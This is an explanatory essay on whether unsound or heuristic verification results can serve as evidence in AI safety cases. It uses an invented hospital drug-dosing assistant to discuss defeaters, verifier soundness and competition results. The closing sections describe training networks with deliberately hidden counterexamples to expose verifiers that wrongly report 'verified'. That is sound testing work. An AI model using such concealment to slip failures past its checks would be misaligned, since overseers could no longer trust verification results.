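# Should unsound or heuristic verification count as evidence in AI safety cases?

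## Safety cases and the kinds of verification result

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. The practice began in Britain's nuclear industry in 1965, in response to the Windscale reactor fire of 1957. After later accidents, it spread to offshore oil, the railways and, most recently, high-rise housing (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, 2025). The regulator sets a goal, and the operator argues that the system meets it. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) have since adopted the idea, and the safety frameworks of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both include safety cases (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026).

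Some of the evidence can come from a verifier, a program that tries to establish that a stated property holds for every input in a stated range. Verifiers can be wrong, so a developer whose verifier returns "verified" for part of a system has to decide what to write in the safety case. The developer could write that the property holds, which may be false, or only that the tool reported that it holds, which is true but tells a reviewer little about whether anyone will come to harm. The question is whether such a verdict counts as evidence and, if so, for which claim.

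### A hospital assistant

An invented example gives the question something to work on. A hospital installs an assistant for one drug on its adult wards. A small neural network takes a patient's weight, age and kidney function and proposes a dose in milligrams. An ordinary program parses the orders that come from the network and from doctors, and it refuses to pass on to the pharmacy any dose above a limit of 10 milligrams. A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, answers staff questions about the drug. The safety case makes one claim about each part:

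- The dose claim: for every patient whose weight, age and kidney function lie within the stated ranges, the network proposes at most 10 milligrams.
- The order claim: whatever orders arrive, and in whatever sequence, the program never passes on a dose above 10 milligrams.
- The advice claim: fewer than one in 100,000 of the language model's answers to staff recommend exceeding the limit or explain how to get round it.

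The dose claim and the order claim are universal, so a single exception would make either false. The advice claim is about a rate, because the developer doubts that a claim of "never" would hold for a week of staff questions.

Habli and colleagues discuss an AI system that recommends treatment for sepsis in intensive care. One clinical hazard is that the system recommends a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure, for a patient whose blood pressure is already high. The corresponding technical measure is to penalise the model for that behaviour, and Habli and colleagues want the safety argument to let a reader trace the connection between the hazard and the measure.

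### Claims, arguments and evidence

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a claim as a true-or-false statement about a property of a particular object. Evidence is an artefact, such as a test log or a proof, that establishes facts people can trust. The argument is the rule that connects the evidence to the claim. In the hospital's safety case, the top claim is that the assistant is acceptably safe for dosing this drug on these wards. The writer splits it into narrower claims, including the three above, until evidence can support each one directly.

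A verifier's verdict enters the safety case at that last step, from evidence to the lowest claim. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, advise taking this step in two stages. The writer first makes a claim about "something measured", which describes what the evidence is, such as "this version of the verifier, run on this network file with this property, returned 'verified'." The claim above it is about "something useful" and describes what the evidence means. In this example, that would be the dose claim.

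They illustrate why the separation matters with an example from the Second World War. The US Army Air Force wanted to know where extra armour would save the most aircraft. Its survey of damaged planes found 1.73 bullet holes per square foot in the fuselage and 1.11 in the engine section, which seemed to favour armouring the fuselage. But the survey covered only planes that had returned, so it measured how much damage each section could take without bringing the plane down. The statistician Abraham Wald therefore advised armouring the sections with fewer holes. The data were fine, but it was a mistake to infer the useful claim, about where armour would save the most aircraft, from the measured one. A "verified" verdict invites the same mistake because readers may take the word to mean that the useful claim has been established.

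A step in an argument is deductive if true premises guarantee its conclusion, and inductive if they only make it likely. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) work through a hypothetical safety case fragment with both kinds of step in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*. The developer claims it could detect a new type of cyberattack and take its AI system offline within seven days. Three narrower claims support this, about monitoring for incidents, revising the safety case and carrying out an emergency shutdown. They do not guarantee that the developer would meet the seven-day limit, because time might pass between one activity and the next. The step becomes deductive only when the writer adds a side-claim that the activities follow one another without delay. Lower in the argument, a successful test of the emergency protocol supports the claim about shutdown. This step is inductive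 because people under pressure might not follow the protocol.

Researchers disagree about how much inductive reasoning a safety case should allow. Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein (2012), in *Toward a Theory of Assurance Case Confidence*, treat the reasoning in such cases as generally defeasible by later information, however compelling it looks today. Bloomfield and Rushby are stricter. They argue that if the subclaims merely suggest the parent claim, either the step is fallacious or a subclaim is missing, and the gap may hide a safety flaw. They want to confine uncertainty to the evidence at the bottom of the argument. Their two-page summary, *Assurance 2.0 in a Nutshell* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024), still permits an inductive step, provided the writer flags it and takes special care over it.

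Under the stricter view, the developer can make the step from verdict to dose claim deductive by adding a side-claim that whenever this verifier returns "verified", the property holds of the network running on the ward. The dose claim then follows with certainty from the verdict and the side-claim. The side-claim itself needs support from a published proof of the algorithm, a review of the code and a record of tests, and that support is inductive. This moves the uncertainty into a claim about the tool, where reviewers can examine it. If the tool is known to sometimes return "verified" for a property that fails, the side-claim is false as written. The step then has to stay inductive, and its strength depends on how often the tool errs, which raises the problem of quantifying confidence.

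Some tool builders have started to supply what such side-claims need. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation* describes CopilotVerifier, which verifies programs that monitor other systems as they run. One setting displays every proof goal from a successful run, and *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (2026) sketches an assurance case that could also list the verifier's assumptions for an auditor. The work of making this evidence acceptable to auditors is unfinished. *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases for Robotic Software Models* (2026) points to reusable argument patterns with the same purpose, in which the writer records a tool's assumptions, its guarantees and the conditions under which they apply.

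### Defeaters

A defeater is a specific reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence, or the step from evidence to claim. Barrett and colleagues distinguish three kinds, and the dose claim can illustrate each.

A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the claim itself is false. For example, a pharmacist finds a patient, well inside the stated ranges, for whom the network proposes 14 milligrams. An undermining defeater is a reason to doubt the evidence, such as the discovery that the developer ran the verifier on last month's version of the network. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the claim. For example, the verdict is genuine and concerns the right network, but the check covered patients only up to 100 kilograms, while the claim covers patients up to 150.

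Only the rebutting defeater shows that the claim is false. With the other two, the network may still be safe, but the developer has lost the reason for believing that it is. Goodenough and colleagues give the example of a man named Harry, whom people take for a British citizen because he was born in Bermuda. If both his parents were foreigners without settled status there, his birthplace no longer establishes that he is a citizen, though he may have acquired citizenship some other way.

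Rushby (2017), in *Assurance and Assurance Cases*, does not find the classification useful and cares more that reviewers search for defeaters systematically. In one of his examples, verification evidence is defeated if the theorem prover behind it *might* be unsound. Almost any verifier might be unsound, so by this standard nearly every verification result has a defeater.

A defeater is something to investigate, so this does not disqualify the evidence. In the procedure that Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024) set out in *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0*, a reviewer may begin with a vague doubt, which the developer then sharpens and examines. Until that is done, the doubted claim and every claim that depends on it, up to the top of the case, count as unsupported. The developer may refute the defeater and keep the record as commentary, find it correct and change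 the argument or the system, or openly accept the flaw as a residual risk if it is small enough. *Defeater Cards* (2026) recommends recording the rationale even for a dismissed defeater, so that a later reviewer can audit the decision. Its examples of defeaters include known limitations of an evaluation method and evidence whose scope does not match the claim, both of which are common with verifiers.

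### What a verdict establishes

A verifier can return "true", "false" or "unknown". *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) defines the two standard virtues of a verifier, soundness and completeness, by when it returns "true". A verifier is sound if the property holds whenever it returns "true". It is complete if it returns "true" whenever the property holds, which in practice means "given enough time". A false verification is a "true" result when a counterexample exists, meaning an input in the stated range for which the property fails.

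Soundness and completeness are each of little use alone, since a program that always returned "unknown" would be sound and one that always returned "true" would be complete. Useful tools lie between these extremes, and the ones of interest for safety are sound but incomplete. Many of them compute a range that is certain to contain every output of the network but may be wider than necessary. Suppose the highest dose the network proposes for anyone in the stated ranges is 9.1 milligrams, and the verifier's upper bound is 10.4. The dose claim is true, but the verifier must return "unknown" because its calculation hasn't ruled out a dose of 10.4. *FAME* (2026) describes this as bounds too loose to prove a true property. An "unknown" is therefore no evidence against the network.

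The scoring in the annual competition for neural network verifiers strongly favors soundness. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a correct answer earns 10 points, whether the property holds or is violated, while an incorrect answer loses 150 and "unknown" scores zero. A tool that guessed would have to be right more than 15 times in 16 to gain points on average.

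The hospital's safety case can include four kinds of verification result. The developer can try to prove the dose claim with a sound but incomplete verifier, which bounds the network's output. For the order claim, the developer might run a bounded check, which examines every behaviour up to a stated size, such as every sequence of up to five orders, and nothing larger. For the advice claim, the developer can sample questions at random or use red-teaming, in which people or programs search for a question that draws out a dangerous answer. Where failures are too rare to appear in any sample of practical size, the developer can compute a heuristic estimate, which depends on an unproved assumption. For example, the estimate might assume that answers far over the limit become rarer at the same steady pace as answers slightly over it.

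| Kind of result | What a favourable outcome establishes | What an unfavourable outcome establishes | Sound? Complete? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound but incomplete proof | The property holds for every input in the range | "Unknown" settles nothing; a counterexample, if the tool also finds one, refutes the property | Sound, not complete |
| Bounded check | No failure up to the bound, and nothing about larger cases | A counterexample refutes the property | Sound for the bounded property, unsound for the unbounded one |
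| Red-teaming or sampling | No failure among the inputs tried | A counterexample refutes a universal property | Complete but not sound, if one reads "nothing found" as "true" |
| Heuristic estimate | A low failure rate, if the assumption holds | A high failure rate, if the assumption holds | Neither |

Red-teaming counts as complete by the reasoning of Szász and colleagues. If no bad input exists, a search will never find one, so a searcher who reports "true" after every fruitless search will always report "true" when the property holds. But the same searcher will also report "true" whenever a bad input exists and the search misses it. Szász and colleagues also require the search to use the deployed implementation of the network. Searches can usually meet this condition, which gives testing one advantage over proofs about a mathematical model of the network.

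### Counterexamples and clean searches

One counterexample refutes a universal claim, but confirming examples do not prove it, however many there are. The dose claim is false if even one patient in the stated ranges has a proposed dose of 14 milligrams, and it would remain unproved after a million patients with acceptable doses.

The verification competition relies on this asymmetry. Its organisers generally do not know the right answer to a problem in advance, so when two tools disagree, they count the one that reported a violation as correct exactly when it supplies a valid counterexample. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but there is no comparably easy way to check a claim that no violation exists.

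The counterexample does need confirming, and this can be difficult because computers round their arithmetic. An input close to the boundary may violate the property on one machine and satisfy it on another. Earlier competitions allowed a small tolerance in the constraints, so two contradictory answers could both count as correct, as Ladner and colleagues explain. In 2026 the organisers required the input to meet its constraints exactly and recomputed the output in one fixed software environment. If the output met its constraints only to within one ten-thousandth, the tool kept its points, but its counterexample could not overturn another tool's proof.

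Tools also report violations that don't exist. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) tested seven general-purpose software verifiers, each on 912 problems about neural networks written as program code. Most attempts ended without a conclusion, and 3% of the verdicts were wrong, some reporting violations in safe code and others passing unsafe code as safe. The tool CBMC reported 305 genuine violations and 121 false ones, but never passed unsafe code as safe. PeSCo made the opposite error, giving 24 correct verifications and 10 false ones. False verifications are much more serious for a safety case, because they give no sign that anything is wrong. A false alarm takes time to investigate, but running the code usually exposes it.

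AI safety cases so far rely heavily on searches that found no problems, and Feakins and colleagues object to this. As they see it, developers present a system as safe because they could not find problems with it at deployment. They contrast this with aerospace, where an engine is fit to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and tests are one step among many. The criticism is fair for universal claims, but it has less force against a claim that allows a few failures, like the one about the language model's advice. The asymmetry between finding a failure and finding none largely disappears there, because one dangerous answer does not refute "fewer than one in 100,000", and a large enough random sample with no dangerous answers can support it.

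### Three meanings of "unsound"

People call a verification result unsound for three different reasons, and each calls for a different repair.

Some methods are unsound by design. Someone who checks all sequences of up to five orders knows that the check will miss any fault that needs a sixth, and accepts this because a full check is infeasible. The defeater is therefore known in advance. It is an undercutting defeater because, even when the check works as intended, finding no failure in sequences of up to five orders does not imply that there are none in longer sequences. The developer can narrow the claim to match the check, or argue separately that longer sequences introduce no new failures.

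Other tools use algorithms that have been proven sound, but programming errors make the tools themselves unsound. *SoundnessBench* (2024) reports such bugs in three well-established neural network verifiers, Marabou, NeuralSAT and α,β-CROWN, the last of which took first place in the 2026 competition. It found them by testing the verifiers on networks trained to contain hidden counterexamples. A bug of this kind undermines the evidence itself, and nobody can allow for it in advance without knowing where it is. The remedy is to fix the program and run it again or, better, to have a separate program check the proof.

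A sound verifier can also correctly prove a statement that differs from the one in the safety case. Szász and colleagues argue that this is normal in neural network verification. The verifiers they examined analyze an ideal network that computes with exact real numbers, while the hospital runs one that rounds. In exact arithmetic, 2<sup>24</sup> + 1 − 2<sup>24</sup> equals 1. On a computer using single-precision numbers, which hold only about seven decimal digits, the 1 is lost to rounding in the first addition and the result is 0. Szász and colleagues prove that a guarantee about the ideal network need not hold for the one in use.

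The mismatch can also arise in the requirements, the assumptions or the specification. Rushby identifies four claims that connect what a customer wants to what a computer does: the requirements capture the customer's intent, the assumptions describe the world correctly, the specification satisfies the requirements, and the implementation satisfies the specification. A verifier that checks the dose network against its limit addresses only the last claim. A network that proposed zero milligrams for every patient would stay within the limit, and a flawless verifier would confirm this, but patients who needed the drug would not get it.

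## What a sound but incomplete verifier proves about a neural network

A neural network is a function that turns a list of numbers, x, into one or more other numbers. To verify something about it, the developer supplies a region C of inputs and a function h that is positive when the network's output is acceptable. The verifier then tries to prove that

for all x in C, h(x) > 0.

For the dose claim, x holds a patient's weight, age and kidney function, and C contains every combination within the stated ranges. The function h(x) is 10 milligrams minus the proposed dose. (Strictly, h(x) > 0 rules out a dose of exactly 10 as well, which is slightly more than the claim needs.)

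Most research concerns a different property, local robustness, which *SoundnessBench* also uses. Here C is a small neighbourhood of one input, such as all images that differ from a given photograph by at most a small fixed amount in each pixel. The function h is the network's score for the correct label minus its highest score for any other label. If h is positive throughout C, no change within that limit can alter the classification.

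### Bounds on a tiny network

The simplest sound method is interval bound propagation, which carries ranges of numbers through the network instead of single numbers. Take a network with two inputs, x<sub>1</sub> and x<sub>2</sub>, each between 0 and 1, and the output

y = ReLU(x<sub>1</sub> − x<sub>2</sub>) + ReLU(x<sub>2</sub> − x<sub>1</sub>).

ReLU, a common building block of neural networks, leaves a positive number alone and turns a negative one into zero. The method proceeds as follows:

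1. Both inputs lie between 0 and 1, so x<sub>1</sub> − x<sub>2</sub> lies between −1 and 1, and so does x<sub>2</sub> − x<sub>1</sub>.
2. ReLU removes the negative values, so each of the two terms lies between 0 and 1.
3. The sum y therefore lies between 0 and 2.

The network computes the distance between x<sub>1</sub> and x<sub>2</sub>, which is never more than 1. Suppose the developer wants to prove that y is below 1.5. The property is true, but the verifier's upper bound is 2, so it has to return "unknown". The bound is too high because the third step added two maxima that can't occur for the same input. The first term reaches 1 only when x<sub>1</sub> is 1 and x<sub>2</sub> is 0, and the second term is then 0.

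Such errors compound in deeper networks. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, measured this while splitting a verifier's work between two processors. To reduce communication between the processors, they used plain interval bounds for some of the inner layers, then compared the final bounds with those from a tighter method. The two sets of bounds agreed almost perfectly for a network with two layers of 256 neurons, but differed by up to 5.6 with four layers and up to 792 with six. The wider bounds were still sound, but a bound that is off by several hundred will rarely prove anything useful.

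The tighter method in that comparison, CROWN, expresses every bound as a linear function of the original inputs, so it keeps track of how neurons depend on each other. If a number z lies between −1 and 1, then ReLU(z) is never more than (z + 1)/2, the straight line that joins the two ends of the curve. For the tiny network this gives

y ≤ (x<sub>1</sub> − x<sub>2</sub> + 1)/2 + (x<sub>2</sub> − x<sub>1</sub> + 1)/2 = 1.

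The inputs cancel, and the bound is exact, partly by luck. At z = 0 the line is half a unit above the true value of ReLU, and in a larger network such gaps seldom cancel. A refinement called α-CROWN also draws a line below each ReLU and adjusts that line's slope for each neuron to make the final bound as tight as it can.

When the bounds are still too loose, a verifier can split the problem into cases, a procedure called branch and bound. Plain intervals are then enough for the tiny network. If x<sub>1</sub> is at least x<sub>2</sub>, the second term is zero and the first is at most 1. If x<sub>1</sub> is smaller, the first term is zero and the second is at most 1. The two cases cover every input, so y never exceeds 1 and the property holds. On a real network, the verifier keeps splitting the unsettled cases until it has proved them all, found a counterexample or run out of time.

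Branch and bound is complete for ReLU networks if it has unlimited time. But every neuron whose input might be positive or negative can double the number of cases. Verifying robustness for these networks is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every instance. Checking a single property can take days, so even a complete verifier is incomplete in practice when it has a deadline.

### The dose network again

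In the earlier example, the verifier's upper bound on the dose was 10.4 milligrams, although the highest dose the network proposes is 9.1. Suppose the developer splits the patients at 95 kilograms and obtains bounds of 9.6 for the lighter group and 9.9 for the heavier one. These bounds prove the dose claim without any change to the network.

A faulty network whose highest dose was 10.3 could have produced the same first bound of 10.4, so nobody could tell the two networks apart from the bound alone. Ataei (2026), in *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention*, raises this problem for verifiers of language-model components and proposes a bound with a computable limit on its own error, which the usual tools do not provide. If the developer knew that 10.4 was at most 0.2 above the true maximum, then some patient would have to receive at least 10.2 milligrams, and the "unknown" would become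 a refutation.

A "verified" verdict supports the dose claim on four conditions, even if the verifier has no bugs:

- The region must contain every patient the network will meet. A patient who weighs 151 kilograms lies outside it, and so does one whose missing kidney result the ward's software records as −1.
- The property must be the one that matters, and a limit on the dose does not ensure the right dose.
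- The weights, meaning the numbers the network learned in training, must be exactly those the verifier examined. Even compressing the network to run on a cheaper machine calls for a new proof.
- The arithmetic must match that of the ward's computer, rounding included. The developers of some tools, such as PyRAT, build an allowance for rounding into their bounds.

The developer can check the third condition mechanically by comparing the verified file with the installed one. The first condition takes more work to check because it depends on which patients come to the hospital. The simplest fix is to add a few lines of ordinary code that reject any input outside the region.

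### How far such proofs reach

The dose network has three inputs, so it is within reach of current tools. A standard test problem, ACAS Xu, consists of 45 networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each has five inputs and 300 neurons. When researchers first tried to verify properties of these networks, some runs took days and others never finished. The 2025 competition for neural network verifiers allowed 116 seconds for each property, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025). The winner, α,β-CROWN, proved 1,493 properties across the main track and found counterexamples to 1,082 others.

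The largest network in the competition was VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, but the size of the input region affects difficulty at least as much as the parameter count. Some of the VGG16 properties allow only one pixel to change, which leaves most neurons fixed on or off, so the verifier has few cases to split. Another set of problems, MetaRoom, concerns robots that recognise objects indoors, and its properties cover camera movements of about a hundredth of a millimetre. A proof of such a property is valid, but it covers much less than a reader might take "verified for camera motion" to mean.

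Memory is another limit. In 2026 Vorobyov and Ilyushin fully proved one property of a CIFAR-100 image classifier from the competition's collection, with the network's weights divided between two graphics processors. During branch and bound, the adjustable slopes that α-CROWN stores for each neuron filled the memory, not the weights as they had expected. Dividing the weights does not reduce the memory that the slopes use.

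Verification is less advanced for transformers, the type of network behind language models. The competition's benchmark for vision transformers contains two networks of roughly 70,000 parameters, with two or three layers each. Its proposers deliberately made them small and replaced a standard component with one that is easier to verify. The networks classify about 60% of ordinary test images correctly.

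One benchmark, safeNLP, comes close to the hospital's advice claim. In it, a language model converts a sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and a network with about 4,000 parameters sorts the result into two classes. One of its two datasets is about harmful advice from medical chatbots. The benchmark's creators generate rewordings of a sentence, convert them all to numbers and draw the smallest box that contains them. A verifier then tries to prove that the small network classifies every point in the box correctly. The creators suggest that a hospital could use such a network as a filter in front of its language model, but the proof would cover only the filter. Nobody has proved anything about the language model that turns sentences into numbers, so a nurse's rewording could land outside the box.

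Ataei tested a method on the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small, a language model OpenAI released in 2019. An attention head determines which of the preceding words the model draws on and what it copies from them. For each head, the method bounds how far the output can move in a chosen direction when the head's inputs change slightly. The bounds were tighter than CROWN's on every head, typically by a factor of four to twenty. Ataei also found that an algorithm can compute the exact worst case efficiently if the "query" (the word the head is gathering information for) stays fixed, but that the problem is NP-hard with as few as two words if the query varies too. Encouragingly for text, the exact worst case is again computable when the possible substitutions are limited to a list of particular words.

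*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) certifies other facts about attention over a small neighbourhood of inputs, such as whether the same few words receive the most attention. Such facts could support a claim about how one component behaves, but they don't support the advice claim because they don't limit what the whole model writes.

### Proofs about average performance

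The advice claim is about a rate, so it doesn't need a proof that covers the worst input. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) proved lower bounds on a model's average accuracy, using an understanding of how the model works to shorten the proof.

Gross and colleagues trained 151 very small transformers to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. There are about 16.8 million such sequences, so a computer can run a model on all of them, and the record of that run is a very long proof of the model's exact accuracy. They then examined the models' weights and found a simple mechanism. The model pays more attention to larger numbers, roughly 3.4 times more for each step up, and copies whatever it attends to. Knowing this, they could check the attention and copying parts separately and skip most of the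 sequences.

| Proof strategy | Arithmetic operations | Average accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model on every sequence | about 2<sup>47</sup> | 99.92% |
| Check the model's parts separately | about 2<sup>25</sup> | 95.3% |
| Rely more heavily on the explanation | about 2<sup>21</sup> | 70.2% |

The second strategy needs about four million times fewer operations than the first, and the accuracy it proves is less than five percentage points lower. Shortening the proof further sacrifices more accuracy. The explanation doesn't account for everything in the weights, and the remainder looks like noise. This noise hardly affects the network's answers in practice, but the proof has to allow for its pieces combining in the most damaging way. Some proofs that handled the noise more crudely were about as long as the shortest in the table but established an accuracy of only 35%, or practically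 zero.

This kind of bound has the right form for the advice claim but would have to be far stronger. A proved accuracy of 95.3% still allows one error in 21 answers, and the hospital wants fewer than one in 100,000. The hospital would also need to define formally what counts as a dangerous answer and which questions staff ask, which is harder than defining "the largest of four numbers".

Later work has mostly used compact proofs to grade explanations. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents them this way because a better explanation allows a tighter bound and a shorter proof. Gross and colleagues had to design their proofs by hand. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines a way to automate this using a crosscoder, a second network trained to describe a model's internal activity as a combination of separate features. In principle, this yields a proof for any model on which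 a crosscoder can be trained. For a story-writing model with 33 million parameters, the errors from interactions between features were too large for the proof to establish anything about the whole model, though bounds for single layers were informative. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) similarly concludes that compact proofs and a related approach, which uses neural network verifiers to find the part of a model responsible for a behaviour, still work only on small models.

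### The proposal for guaranteed safety

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) sets out a programme for proving things about an AI system's effects on the world and not only about its outputs. A world model describes the consequences of anything the AI system might do, a safety specification defines which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier checks each proposed action against both before the system may carry it out. For the hospital, the world model would have to include the patients, the pharmacy and the nurses who give the drug, and the specification might require that no patient receive more than 10 milligrams in a day. The argument for all this work is that no test can cover every input and every setting in which people will use a powerful system.

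The *Singapore Consensus* (2025), which grew out of a conference with participants from 11 countries, lists this programme among its research priorities. Its contributors hope for risk bounds like those for jet engines and nuclear reactors, but concede that current methods cannot give strong assurance about how the most advanced systems behave.

Critics doubt that more research will close the gap. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson argues that any such guarantee applies only to a simplified model of the world. Dickson's example is NASA's Perseverance mission to Mars. Engineers had guarantees that the lander's software would run as designed, but nobody had proved that the lander would reach the ground safely, or even that a faulty transistor wouldn't stop the computer. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used tool for randomised software testing, argues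 in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that if a proof relies on a world model, someone must still show that the model matches reality. Hatfield-Dodds would rather ask directly what could go wrong. The talk adds that a network with a few billion parameters, small by current standards, is already far too big for verification tools.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* argues that a world model can be trustworthy without being exact. For example, a model that predicts only that a temperature is below 50 degrees is correct whether the true value is 20 or 45. The approach needs a sound over-approximation, which covers everything that could happen and possibly more. The guarantee can also be probabilistic, for example that the chance of some failure is at most 1%. As a further safeguard, a monitor can compare events with the model's predictions and switch to a simpler backup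 system when they diverge.

The reply is right about soundness, but it faces the same difficulty as the tiny network, on a much larger scale. A model of the ward that allows for everything a tired nurse might do will also allow for a double dose, so the verifier can prove nothing. One commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* calls it "risible" to expect over-approximations that are both sound and informative. Whether they exist for a given setting is an empirical question. They seem plausible for a pump or a railway signal and much less so for a conversation. The commenter also objects that a real guarantee would make a monitor pointless. This objection is weaker, because the guarantee holds only while the world model is accurate, and the monitor checks whether it is.

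The programme's main public funder, Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, has meanwhile changed course. It launched Safeguarded AI in 2024, partly to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through verified gatekeepers. In the revised plan of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann judges timely international agreement on this less likely than before. The agency has moved £18 million from training AI models to building tools that AI agents can use to write formal models and proofs, and the first application is cybersecurity. Hatfield-Dodds also welcomes using AI to write verified software, though not as a substitute for making learned systems safe. In the hospital, this work would most help the program that parses orders and would do little for the language model.

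### A claimed limit in principle

The obstacles so far have been the computing power that verification needs and the difficulty of modelling the world. Hasan (2026) argues in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* that verification also has a limit that no amount of computing power could remove.

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of symbols, K(x), is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A million zeros have low complexity because a short program can print them. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has high complexity, because there is no shorter way to specify it than to write it out. Hasan treats a single use of an AI system as a string x, which contains the input, the output and the policy that the output must obey. P(x) means that the output obeys the policy. The verifier is a formal system that proves only true statements and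 whose proofs a program can list. Hasan proves that every such verifier has a threshold, and that for any n above it the verifier cannot prove any statement of the form "P(x) and K(x) > n".

Suppose the system could prove "P(x) and K(x) > 1,000,000" for some string x. Someone could then write a program that goes through the system's proofs in order, stops at the first one of this form and prints the x it mentions. This program has to contain the rules of the system, a search procedure and the number 1,000,000, which might take a few thousand symbols. It prints x, so the complexity of x is at most a few thousand. But the system has proved that the complexity is above a million, and it proves only true statements. This is a contradiction, so the system cannot prove such a statement for any x.

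Hasan concludes from this that no fixed verifier can certify all the compliant cases above a given complexity, but that does not follow. The theorem rules out proofs of a combined statement, that P(x) holds and that x is complex, and only the part about complexity makes the statement unprovable. If P(x) is replaced with something trivial, such as "x equals x", the argument still works, and the theorem becomes a result that the mathematician Gregory Chaitin published in 1974. A safety case needs to prove only P(x). Suppose the policy is that the dose in a record must not exceed 10 milligrams. A program that reads the dose and compares it with 10 can certify every compliant record, however long and irregular the patient's data. The same is true of any policy that a program can decide, because the trace of the program's run is itself a proof.

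Hasan recommends instead attaching to each output a certificate of compliance that a program can check, but this alternative has a related problem. Under Hasan's definitions, a verifier certifies a case when a fixed checker accepts some proof of P(x), and a certificate is such a proof. If the conclusion were correct, the alternative would therefore fail in the same cases.

No program can decide, for every possible program, whether it will ever stop. Alfonseca and colleagues used this fact to argue that nobody could show that a superintelligent system is safe. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, points out that the argument is about arbitrary programs. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is predictable. Engineers verify much more complicated programs, and they can also choose to build systems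 that are easy to verify.

The dose claim could in principle be settled by running the network on every possible input. The network takes three numbers, and if the computer stores each in 32 bits, there are at most 2<sup>96</sup> possible inputs. Testing them all at a billion inputs a second would take about 2.5 trillion years, so the developer needs bounds that cover many inputs at once.

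## Tests of neural network verifiers on problems with known answers

One counterexample is enough to expose a false verification, but somebody has to find it. If a network fails on many inputs in the region, a quick search will find one. On a hard problem, the search finds nothing, most verifiers run out of time, and perhaps one returns "verified". That verifier may be better than the others or it may have a bug, and its output doesn't show which.

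The annual competition for neural network verifiers has the same difficulty. Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* that its organisers treat a property as true when no tool produces a counterexample. A false verification that no tool refutes therefore earns the same 10 points as a real proof. People who propose benchmarks often remove problems on which a quick search finds a counterexample, because these are too easy. This can make the difficulty worse, since those problems are the most likely to catch an unsound tool. Kaulen and colleagues report that the proposers of one image-classification benchmark deliberately kept some of these problems, about 18% of the total, to help identify unsound results.

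### Marabou in the 2023 competition

The 2023 competition included a benchmark of 200 problems about two small vision transformers. The α,β-CROWN team proposed the benchmark and had filtered out problems for which a search with 1,000 random starting points found a counterexample. No entrant refuted any of the remaining problems. Marabou, which finished second overall, verified all of them, but the α,β-CROWN team then discovered that these verdicts were unsound.

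In *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)*, Brix, Bak and colleagues (2023) explain what happened. Marabou first computed bounds on the network's internal values, then passed the remaining question to Gurobi, a commercial optimisation program, as a list of constraints that any counterexample would have to satisfy. If Gurobi reported "infeasible", meaning that no values satisfied the constraints, Marabou returned "verified". But on these networks, which multiply variables together as well as adding them, Gurobi could report "infeasible" where counterexamples should have existed.

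A proof that Marabou's own algorithm is sound would not have helped, because Gurobi is part of the trusted base, meaning everything that must work correctly for the verdict to be true. The two best tools of the 2025 competition, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, also rely partly on Gurobi.

### Planting counterexamples

*SoundnessBench*, by Zhou, Shen and colleagues, cites the Marabou case as a reason to test verifiers on problems whose answers are known in advance. It uses a network trained to fail at one chosen point in the region being verified, but not at points a search is likely to check. A verifier that returns "verified" for that region is wrong, regardless of other tools' results.

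The networks are small and their data are random numbers. Each problem starts from an input of 10, 25 or 75 numbers with one of two labels, and the region allows every number to change by up to 0.2 or 0.5. Zhou and colleagues pick a point near a corner of the region, where every number has changed by at least 98% of the permitted amount, and assign it the wrong label. Training then has two goals that conflict:

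- At the planted point, the network must prefer the wrong label, but training stops pushing once the wrong label leads by 0.01. A larger lead would make the point easier to find.
- Everywhere else, the network must give the right label. At each round of training, a search looks for misclassified inputs and the network learns to classify them correctly.

Correcting the latest mistakes tended to bring back old ones, so each round also reuses the search results from the previous 300 rounds. On four test configurations, training with these earlier results hid between 5.8 and 10 out of 10 counterexamples on average, while training without them hid none.

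A planted point counts as hidden only if it also survives much heavier attacks, including one with 1,000 random starts of 5,000 steps each. Of 260 planted points in 26 networks, 206 survived. In two networks that Zhou and colleagues examined more closely, the nearest correctly classified input was on average less than a thousandth of a unit away, so the misclassified region around each point is tiny. Zhou and colleagues also added 260 ordinary problems without planted points, so that a developer could not pass the test by assuming every property was false.

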